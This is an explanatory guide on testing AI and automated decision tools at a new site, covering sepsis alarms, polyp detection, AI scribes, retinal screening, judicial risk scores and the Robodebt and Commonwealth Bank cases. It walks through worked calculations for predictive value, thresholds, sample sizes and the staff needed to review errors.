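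A threshold that works for one group of patients may not work for another, even when nobody has retrained the model. Patel and colleagues compare two studies that used a threshold of 45 on Epic's end-of-life model. It had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with advanced cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among people aged 65 and over in general. The cancer patients were much more likely to die within a year, and more of them had high scores whether or not they died.

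Length of stay can also affect the number of false alarms. Version 2 scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a patient without sepsis who stays longer has more chances to set one off. The typical patient had 93 scores at Michigan but only 11 at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland.

### How many alarms will be right

PPV can be worked out from three figures:

PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ [(sensitivity × incidence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence)]

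Incidence here is the share of patients who develop sepsis. For Michigan:

(0.60 × 0.041) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.041) + (0.17 × 0.959)] = 0.13

About one alarm in eight is correct. At a hospital where only 1.8% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give:

(0.60 × 0.018) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.018) + (0.17 × 0.982)] = 0.06

Now only one alarm in 16 is correct. Buyers can do this calculation before signing a contract, using the vendor's accuracy figures and their own count of cases.

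But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same at the new site, and they may not be. At MetroHealth, incidence was 1.8% and PPV was 0.20, more than three times the value calculated from Michigan's sensitivity and specificity. MetroHealth's specificity was 0.96, compared with 0.83 at Michigan, probably because many of its patients came in briefly with minor problems and were easy to rule out. The calculation is a useful first estimate, but testing the model on the hospital's own data can show that it is wrong.

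### The same scores under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues' study shows how much depends on the definition of a true case. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 past visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, then ran it silently on 198,494 later ones. They scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
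| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing the definition of sepsis moved AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the difference between the best and worst of Wong and colleagues' four health systems. A vendor could therefore make a model look better by choosing a different definition. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but its alarms were less reliable than those under Sepsis-3. At a balanced threshold, PPV was 6.8% under SEP-1 and 11.4% under Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients met the SEP-1 definition.

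Two models' accuracy figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. For its own test, a hospital should choose the definition that best matches the patients it wants staff to treat differently.

### A model that transferred well

Sepsis Watch, which Duke University has used since 2018, is a more encouraging example. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Its AUROC there ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports an AUROC of 0.882 on Duke data held back from training and 0.943 on later Duke patients. So the model ranked patients about as well in Ohio as in North Carolina, even though its training data were at least four years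 older than the Ohio records.

Two features of the test probably helped. The researchers looked only at the first 36 hours after patients arrived in the emergency department, where the mix of mild and serious illness makes sepsis easier to pick out. They also defined sepsis by test results, vital signs and a blood culture order, which should depend less on local custom than billing codes do.

Even so, the thresholds had to be adjusted locally. If each department set its threshold so that one in five alarms was correct, the model would catch 76% of sepsis cases at the main hospital in Akron but only 27% at one of the stand-alone emergency departments. The researchers, who included members of Duke's own team, used old records, so they tested the model's accuracy and not whether it helped patients. They recommended running a silent trial, in which front-line clinicians check the flagged patients,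 before choosing a threshold.

### Running the test

A hospital can first test the model on old records, which is quick and may be enough to rule it out. A silent run is the better test because it uses the data available at the moment of prediction, when some may be late or missing. Clinicians also don't see the alarms, so the alarms can't influence the results. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated version 2's accuracy, since clinicians were already seeing its alarms. They had wanted to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alarms for patient care.

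Before the run starts, the hospital should write down its definition of a true case and have clinicians test it by checking some records by hand. Dutta and colleagues checked 35. The hospital should also decide which scores came early enough to count. Version 2's performance drops less than version 1's did when only early scores count. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 performed as well before doctors had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics as it did overall. But when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactic acid test, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

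The run has to last long enough to collect plenty of true cases. The total number of patients matters less, because sensitivity depends only on those who have the condition. If a model catches 60% of the true cases in the test, its real sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere in these ranges:

| True cases in the test | Plausible range for sensitivity | Patients needed at 4.1% incidence | Patients needed at 1.8% incidence |
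|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41% to 79% | 610 | 1,390 |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 2,440 | 5,560 |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 9,760 | 22,220 |

MetroHealth sees about 270 patients a day, so it could collect 100 true cases in three weeks. But the two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, so each would need almost a year. A small hospital could pool its results with those of similar hospitals nearby, as long as it also examines its own results separately.

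Evaluators should count alarms the way staff will experience them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently in the Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, using Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. When they judged the model once per hospital stay, by its highest relevant score, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they judged it hour by hour, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

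The per-stay method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and doesn't count earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. The hourly figure has limits too, because it depends on the time window the researchers chose, but nurses who have to answer every alarm need to know it.

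Tuttle and colleagues also tried muting the model for eight hours after each alarm, a common way to spare staff repeated alarms. The hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later ones that would have been correct. A hospital that plans to mute alarms should include the muting in its test.

### Setting the threshold and checking calibration

With its own results in hand, the hospital can choose a threshold by weighing correct alarms against false ones. Suppose it decides that catching one sepsis case early is worth up to nine false alarms. Each false alarm then costs a ninth of a correct one, and the net benefit is:

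Net benefit = correct alarms − (false alarms ÷ 9)

For every 10,000 patients, the figures from Michigan and MetroHealth give:

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 246 | 1,630 | 65 |
| Michigan's accuracy at 1.8% incidence | 108 | 1,669 | −77 |
| MetroHealth | 108 | about 430 | 60 |

In the middle row, the hospital would be better off with no alarm. It could raise the threshold, which would cut false alarms but miss more cases, and see whether any setting makes the alarm better than none. Patel and colleagues recommend that each institution set its threshold this way instead of following Epic's general guidelines. The hospital also needs enough staff to answer the alarms. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold overall was 9, which would have flagged 21% of visits. For patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 18, so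 one hospital may need more than one threshold.

If staff will read the output as a probability, the hospital must also check calibration, which it can do by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and comparing those predictions with each group's actual sepsis rate. A change in incidence alone can make the predictions inaccurate. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a patient a 20% risk at a hospital where 4.1% of patients develop sepsis. The odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. At a hospital with 1.8% incidence, the overall odds of sepsis are 0.43 times as high, so the patient's odds become 0.25 × 0.43, or about 0.11. This is a risk of about 10%, half what the model would show. The correction assumes that the model separates patients equally well at both hospitals, so the hospital should check the corrected predictions against its own cases.

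### Subgroups and retuning

An acceptable overall result can hide a group for which the model works badly. At Tufts, the threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69, but only 19 of the 54 cases among those under 34. It also flagged almost a third of the older patients who didn't have sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. The hospital could reasonably set different thresholds by age, or tell staff not to be reassured by a low score in a young patient. Estimates for small groups are imprecise, and even 54 cases leave a plausible range of about 22% to 48% for sensitivity among the younger patients.

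Recalibration may be enough if the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are off. If it ranks them badly, the hospital can ask the vendor to retrain it on local data. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 visits for retraining. A hospital the size of the two smallest at Mass General Brigham would need nearly three years to collect that many. Retraining changes what the scores mean, so the hospital then has to choose a new threshold and test the model again on patients who weren't in the retraining data. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from 2024.

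It is unclear how much retraining helps. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had tuned version 2, so the study has no untuned results for comparison. The untuned model at Tufts had a per-stay AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the tuned models. A hospital can measure the effect of retraining at its own site by running the original and retrained models on the same patients.

### Testing outside hospitals

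A bank can't use the hospital figures to estimate how much accuracy a credit model will lose on the bank's own customers, so it should run its own test. Its definition of default matters as much as a hospital's definition of a true case. A model trained to predict payments 90 days late may do badly at a lender that cares about payments 30 days late. The bank also has to wait months to learn who defaulted, but it can save time by scoring applications from two years ago, using only the information it had then.

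A bank's old loan records, however, show whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether those it turned down would have. If the new model would approve many of the people the bank used to reject, the old records can't show how accurate the model is for them. The bank could approve a small random sample of those applicants, with a limit on its losses, and see how many repay.

An office can test a tool that writes letters or answers questions on a sample of its own cases. A benefits office might take 200 recent claims, including some rare and difficult ones, and have the tool draft a letter for each. It would mix the drafts with letters written by staff, and experienced caseworkers would mark them all against local rules without knowing which were which. Even if the tool makes no serious errors in 200 letters, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150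 in every 10,000 letters, so an office that sends many letters would need a larger sample or a person to check each draft.

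## Checking whether people will use the system as they did in the pilot

Even a model that is accurate on a site's own data has an effect only if someone sees its output in time and does something they wouldn't otherwise have done. A sepsis alarm does nothing for a patient if the nurse has muted it or the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Staff may notice and act on the output more reliably during a pilot than they will later, when the tool is no longer new and nobody is studying them.

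### Polyp detection in trials and in ordinary clinics

The best-studied example is AI for colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. Most trials judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

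Very few medical AI tools have as much evidence as those that detect polyps during colonoscopy. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The results favoured AI in 40 of the trials.

Results from everyday practice have been weaker. Hassan, Maselli and Repici (2024), in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, pooled eight non-randomised studies and found no significant gain in detection. Doctors at Stanford University used GI Genius, a product that had done well in earlier randomised trials, in a pragmatic trial that gave them no special instructions. Their detection rates didn't change significantly either.

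Two randomised trials were also disappointing. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, tested one system at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, tested their own system at five German practices.

| Evidence | Patients | Detection rate with AI | Without AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
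|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 randomised trials (Spadaccini and colleagues) | Not given | 44.7% | 36.7% | 8.0 |
| 8 studies of routine use (Hassan and colleagues) | 9,782 | 44% | 38% | 6 |
| Seven hospitals (Maas and colleagues) | 497 | 38.4% | 37.7% | 0.7 (−7.8 to 9.3) |
| German practices (Lux and colleagues) | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |

### Why routine use might bring less

Doctors in most of these trials knew when the AI was on. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, point out that many of these doctors were experienced specialists who also helped write the papers. If they searched more carefully with the AI on, the measured benefit of the software would include the effect of their extra effort.

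People often work differently when someone is watching them. Lux and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who knew their examinations were being timed took longer and found more adenomas. In a randomised trial, observation affects both groups, so it exaggerates the benefit only if it makes doctors try harder with the AI than without it. In a pilot that compares this month with last year, any improvement from the extra effort would look like a benefit of the AI.

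Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study by Sinonquel and colleagues that tried to remove this bias. The doctor worked without seeing the AI's output, while a second person monitored that output. The AI added only 1.1 points to the detection rate, and the extra findings changed the date of the next check-up for 2.3% of patients. This suggests that much of the gain in other trials came from changes in how doctors searched. But doctors who know that a colleague is checking may also search harder, which leaves less for the AI to add.

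Novelty can have a similar effect, which wears off even if the evaluators stay. Some of the Stanford doctors enjoyed trying to spot polyps before the AI did. A contest like that might keep someone alert for a few weeks, but it is unlikely to do so for several years.

Alert fatigue means people stop responding to alarms because so many are false. The Stanford doctors' most common complaint was that the AI drew boxes around bubbles and other harmless things, and 12 of them turned off its sound. That may not have mattered, since the boxes still appeared on the screen. When Watkins and colleagues asked 21 of the doctors whether other doctors there might have ignored the boxes because there were so many, seven agreed and 11 disagreed. In the trial by Maas and colleagues, a typical examination had only two false boxes that lasted more than three seconds, so alert fatigue probably doesn't explain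 that result.

More than four-fifths of the doctors who answered the survey were enthusiastic about AI in colonoscopy before they tried it, so distrust doesn't explain the Stanford result. After using it, but before they learned the results, 43% thought it had improved their overall performance. A pilot that relied on their opinions would have looked much more successful than one that counted adenomas.

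The doctors may also have been too good already to gain much. Maas and colleagues expected a detection rate of 18% without AI but found 37.7%. In the German trial, the four doctors with the lowest rates gained 5.9 percentage points with AI, while the others gained 0.9, although the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The measure also limits the gain, because finding a second adenoma in the same patient doesn't raise the detection rate.

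### How much of the gain remains

The evidence that AI fails in routine use is weak too. Hassan and colleagues rated the certainty of all their findings as very low, because the studies weren't randomised and their results differed substantially. The 6-point difference they found isn't far from the 8 points in the randomised trials. As a ratio of detection rates, their estimate is 1.11 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.28). That interval includes the randomised trials' ratio of 1.21, so the data don't fully support the phrase "lack of effectiveness" in the paper's title.

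Neither of the two disappointing randomised trials was large enough to be conclusive. Combining them, with more weight on the larger one, gives a gain of 1.3 points, with an interval from about −4 to 6. A gain of 8 points therefore looks unlikely in such settings, though a gain of 4 is still plausible. Lux and colleagues calculated that confirming a difference as small as theirs would take more than 6,000 patients in each group.

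Judging the AI by two disappointing trials out of about 50 would also be misleading. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) is a network meta-analysis, which compares several products through a comparator they share, in this case ordinary colonoscopy. It covers 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients, including the trial by Maas and colleagues but not the German one. It found with moderate confidence that three products improved detection: ENDO-AID by 26%, CADEYE by 18% and GI Genius by 15%. These are relative gains, so a clinic that finds adenomas in 25% of patients could expect to find them in 29% to 32%. The results changed little when Shinozaki and colleagues left out trials whose authors had ties to manufacturers, or trials at a single centre.

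Large trials are less vulnerable to chance and selective publication. The five largest in that analysis all favoured the AI, by 2 to 8 points, and together they show a gain of about 5. Five points is a more sensible starting estimate for a hospital than 8, and a hospital whose doctors already have high detection rates should probably expect somewhat less.

The benefit of finding the extra adenomas is less clear. Spadaccini and colleagues report that the 44 trials found 0.16 advanced adenomas per examination with AI and 0.15 without it. Advanced adenomas are the ones most likely to become cancer. The share of patients found to have at least one rose by a relative 16% with AI, so AI may help find dangerous growths as well as harmless ones, but no trial has shown that it prevents cancer.

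### When people come to depend on the tool

Over-reliance, the opposite of alert fatigue, is when people trust the tool so much that they check less carefully themselves. The polyp software can flag only what the camera shows, so it can't help if the doctor hurries past a fold in the bowel wall. Six of the 21 Stanford doctors thought that colleagues might have tried less hard to expose the whole wall because they were using the AI.

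People may also lose skills that they no longer practise. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a Polish study by Budzyn and colleagues that looked at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.1%. A change in which patients had colonoscopies without AI could explain some of the fall, but it is large enough that a hospital should want to know whether its own doctors could cope if the software failed.

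Loss of skill can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. A year later, they find them in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A trial then would show a gain of 6 percentage points, although patients are no better off than they were a year earlier. People running a pilot should measure how well staff perform before they first use the tool. They can also schedule some later sessions without the tool, wherever that is safe, to see whether unaided performance is slipping.

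### Tools that people use only some of the time

Doctors in the polyp trials generally had to use the AI when the trial assigned it. Most office software is optional, and people often don't open it. One example is the AI scribe, which records a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or neither.

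Physicians used the DAX scribe in 33.5% of visits and the Nabla scribe in 29.5%. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%), compared with the group that had no scribe. With DAX it fell by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. The two products' intervals overlap, and physicians rated their performance as similar, so this is only weak evidence that Nabla is better. Both groups also reported less burnout, which may be a good reason to buy a scribe even if it saves little time. But the physicians knew they had been given a new tool, which may have influenced their answers.

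Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, notes that roughly 15% of the physicians with access to a scribe never used it. A simple product shows how much this matters:

Average effect = effect per use × share of eligible cases in which people use the tool

Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If its whole 9.5% saving came from those visits, the saving in them was about 32% (9.5 ÷ 0.295). A vendor could accurately advertise the 32%, but a hospital should base its decision on the 9.5%, which is the saving it could measure across all visits.

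The effect per use also has to include any work the tool creates. Take an invented scribe that saves three minutes of writing per visit but leaves the doctor with a draft to check. For every 100 visits, the clinic would save:

| Share of visits with the scribe | If checking takes 1 minute | If checking takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 60% | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
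| 30% | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

If the licences cost as much as 100 minutes of doctors' time and checking each note takes one minute, doctors must use the scribe in at least half of visits to cover that cost. If checking takes two minutes, even using it in 90% of visits isn't enough.

The added work may fall at a different time of day or on someone else, and a pilot that timed only the writing of notes would miss it. Lobentanzer describes a study of 99 clinicians using DAX, whose documentation time fell by about 46 seconds per patient while their after-hours time in the records system rose significantly. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, found that doctors spent noticeable time tidying up the drafts and had begun to say some things aloud partly so that the scribe would record them.

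A hospital can't assume that requiring everyone to use a scribe would triple its benefit. Physicians presumably choose the visits where it helps most, such as long conversations, and skip those where a note takes 30 seconds to write. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. Those who used one in more than half of their visits saved twice as much time in the records system. But they had chosen to be heavy users, like the pupils who practise most on maths software, so clinicians who are required to use scribes as often may not save as much time.

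Use can also grow. Lobentanzer cites a study of another scribe, Abridge, in which the share of physicians using it rose from 15% to 50% in eight weeks. But the share of notes written with it rose only from 5% to 15%, so reporting just that half the physicians had adopted it would have overstated how much they used it.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Staff may be willing to use a tool but unable to use it as its designers intended. Google built a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses took the photographs and sent them away, and results could take ten weeks. The model could give an answer in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

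For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's eye-screening model. Its designers had set it to reject poor photographs so that its answers would be accurate. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it rejected more than a fifth of all photographs because nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs.

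Slow internet connections caused further delays, since the clinics had to upload each image. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in its first two hours. But the tool helped a great deal when things went smoothly. Beede said that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it.

A stricter limit on image quality can make a model look more accurate but leave more patients without an answer. Buyers should therefore ask for the accuracy and the rejection rate together, and check the rejection rate with their own cameras, rooms and staff.

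The model itself did well in a later study. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The model caught 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who also read the images, with about the same specificity. But the clinics referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, including those with unusable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with the disease. Enrolment ended in March 2020, so the study can't show whether clinics later solved the problems that Beede and colleagues had seen.

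Google's system has screened more than 600,000 patients in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 and found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. So the difficulties in the Thai clinics did not mean that the model itself was poor, and a hospital that had rejected it because of them would have given up a good tool.

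Quick results may encourage people to attend follow-up care. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend a follow-up appointment with a specialist, a benefit that an accuracy test would not have measured.

### Kentucky's judges and their risk scores

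Public agencies face the same problem when an official is free to ignore a score. In Kentucky, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must consider, but need not follow, a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. The statistical tool that produces the score is simpler than today's AI, but the judge's position is much like that of a caseworker with an AI recommendation.

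Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied what happened after the scores became mandatory. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. This is a comparison over time, so other changes may have contributed to both the rise and the fall. Still, an evaluator who stopped after six months would have reported a gain about twice as large as the one that lasted.

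Virginia had a similar experience with a tool that recommended which offenders could safely avoid prison or jail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the typical judge followed that recommendation for only about 40% of the people who received it. If judges had always followed it, the share of eligible offenders who avoided prison or jail could have risen by up to a quarter, but it fell from 34% to 33%.

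Averages hide large differences between judges. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* found that when a risk tool recommended release before trial, 15% of judges followed the advice less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. If a pilot recruited mostly judges from the second group, its results would be a poor guide to how other judges in the courthouse would use the tool.

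How a tool presents its output also affects how people use it. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the predictions that judges saw stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed, and found that the recommendations affected decisions independently of the predictions. An agency that pilots a tool that displays "release recommended" and then rolls out a version that shows only a number has changed the treatment, even if the model is identical.

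### What to measure during the pilot

Organisations should measure use as a share of all cases in which staff could have used the tool, including those in which nobody opened it. For a scribe, that means all visits, and for a benefits office's drafting tool, all letters of the relevant kind. The software's logs are a better source than a survey. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed that a scribe had cut their documentation time, but those beliefs had no overall association with the measured changes. Breaking the figures down by person and by week also helps, because an average of 50% could mean that everyone uses the tool half the time or that half the staff never use it.

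Evaluators should also record overrides, cases in which someone sees the output and decides against it. The rate alone is hard to interpret, because if caseworkers reject 40% of a tool's recommendations, the tool may be bad or the caseworkers may be stubborn. A panel of experienced colleagues could review a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which decision was the tool's. The tool needs work if the panel mostly agrees with the caseworkers. If the panel mostly agrees with the tool, the caseworkers may need better training or a clearer explanation of each recommendation.

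A very low override rate can be a warning sign too, since people who have stopped checking rarely disagree with the system. An office can test for this by slipping a few drafts with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many of them staff catch, as long as someone stops the ones they miss before they go out.

The pilot should continue after the vendor's trainers and other support staff leave, because the rollout sites may never have such help. At Penda's clinics, AI Consult cut treatment errors significantly only once coaches were encouraging clinicians to use it. Suppose a drafting tool saves six minutes per letter when staff use it, and they use it for 70% of letters while the vendor's team is there. The average saving is 4.2 minutes a letter. If use drops to 45% after the team leaves, the average saving drops to 2.7 minutes. An office that needs to save 3.5 minutes a letter to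 cover the tool's cost would lose money if it approved the rollout based on the first figure.

An organisation with several pilot sites could withdraw the support early from a random half of them. If use doesn't fall at those sites, the rollout can go ahead without the support. If it does, the budget should either include permanent support or assume the lower rate of use. The Kentucky gains took years to fade, so even a pilot that lasts several months after the trainers leave may end before the decline does. The same counts are therefore worth continuing once the rollout begins.

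## Anticipating what changes when use expands

Some failures can't appear in a small pilot, however well it is run, because expansion causes them. One keen caseworker may be able to correct all of a tool's mistakes at one office, but not at 200. People may change their behavior once a model makes enough of the decisions that affect them. Prices can reverse direction while a company is still buying, and launch funding can end. Nobody can measure these effects in advance, but a decision-maker can often work out what will cause them.

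Of the five cases that illustrate these changes, only Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, is known to have started with a pilot. Two months before the launch of its AI textbooks, South Korea turned the launch into a voluntary trial. Zillow expanded its house-buying business after early success, and companies did the same with models that predicted mortgage defaults. It is unclear whether the Commonwealth Bank of Australia piloted the voice bot that it expected to replace 45 staff.

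### When errors outnumber the people who correct them

Suppose a tool that processes benefit claims gets 2% of them wrong. The number of people needed to put the errors right is:

Reviewers = claims × error rate × hours per review ÷ hours each reviewer has

If each review takes half an hour and a full-time reviewer has 120 hours a month for the work, the same tool makes very different demands in the pilot and the rollout:

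| Each month | Pilot | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Errors to review | 20 | 4,000 |
| Hours of review | 10 | 2,000 |
| Full-time reviewers | Less than one | 17 |

An experienced caseworker could fit the pilot's ten hours around other work, so the cost might never appear in the pilot's accounts. If the agency then hires ten reviewers for the rollout instead of 17, they can handle 2,400 errors a month, and the backlog grows by 1,600 each month. After six months 9,600 claims are waiting, and a person whose claim goes wrong that day will wait four months for a correction.

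The agency also can't be sure of the 2%. Twenty errors in 1,000 claims are compatible with a true rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the rollout might need between ten and 26 reviewers. It would be sensible to budget for 26 until the first months' figures come in.

All of this assumes that someone knows which claims are wrong. In a pilot, staff can read every claim, but reading 200,000 a month at three minutes each would take 83 people. If staff read a random tenth instead, they would see about 400 of the 4,000 errors. The other 3,600 would reach claimants and be corrected only if the claimants noticed and complained.

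### Robodebt's missing reviewers

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used Robodebt to claim money back from people it believed had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The scheme was rule-based automation, not machine learning; the public inquiry described "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It therefore doesn't show how accurate AI models are, but an agency could repeat its mistakes about volume and staffing with any kind of system.

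Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took the total pay that an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period the employer gave, which was often the whole year. For example, a person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other 13. Spreading the A$13,000 total over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 for each. The person would then appear to have earnings in every fortnight on benefits, and would owe money unless they could prove otherwise.

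Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records only prompted an investigation. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the new scheme targeted 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, with as little work by staff as possible. The letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online.

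The Department of Human Services ran a pilot in May and June 2015, while the online system was still under development. Staff wrote to 1,000 people and then to another 1,600. About 60% did not respond, a much higher share than assumed in the budget, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.

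That 60% non-response rate should have stopped the expansion, because when someone didn't respond, the system calculated the debt by averaging. The department already knew from its own 2014 analysis that just over 95% of debts based on averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. Together, these figures suggested that more than half of the people who got a letter could end up with a wrong debt.

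The department went ahead without a proper evaluation of the pilot. The last part of the online system's limited release, which began in July 2016, involved around 1,000 people. In September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, starting as many cases each week as officers had once reviewed in a year. At the pilot's response rate, 12,000 of each week's letters would go unanswered. If an officer had needed two hours to trace each of those people and check their pay, the work would have occupied 640 full-time staff, and the scheme's savings depended on not employing them.

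By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged pay, or 76% of the people Robodebt's online system had dealt with. The department eventually had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries. After a court case established that averaged pay could not prove a debt, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

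Averaging was inaccurate and unlawful at any scale, but expansion multiplied the harm and removed the officers who used to catch such errors. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that the harms were entirely predictable because the algorithm was so simple. An inexpensive test would have confirmed them by comparing the averaged debts of 100 people from the pilot who hadn't replied with their true debts, calculated from their employers' pay records.

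Better evidence might not have been enough, though. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. An agency can make such deception harder by sending pilot results directly to someone outside the team that wants the rollout.

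### Cutting jobs before the work has gone

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line, which it said was already reducing calls to staff, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The Market Online reports that the bank had expected 2,000 fewer calls a week, but that calls increased.

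Overtime was the sign of trouble. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the Finance Sector Union says the bank was offering staff extra hours, telling team leaders to answer phones, and refusing to be open about call volumes. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased and the jobs were not redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank apologised and let the staff choose between staying and voluntary redundancy.

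The bot may still have worked. Suppose calls to staff would have risen from 50,000 to 55,000 a week without it, and it handled 2,000 of them. Staff would then have 53,000 calls to answer, so the bank would need more people than before even though the bot had done what the bank expected.

The planned cuts would look doubtful even if calls had fallen as expected. A drop of 2,000 calls a week, spread over 45 jobs, is about 44 calls per job, or nine a working day. That would not amount to a full-time job unless the calls were very long or the staff did a lot of other work.

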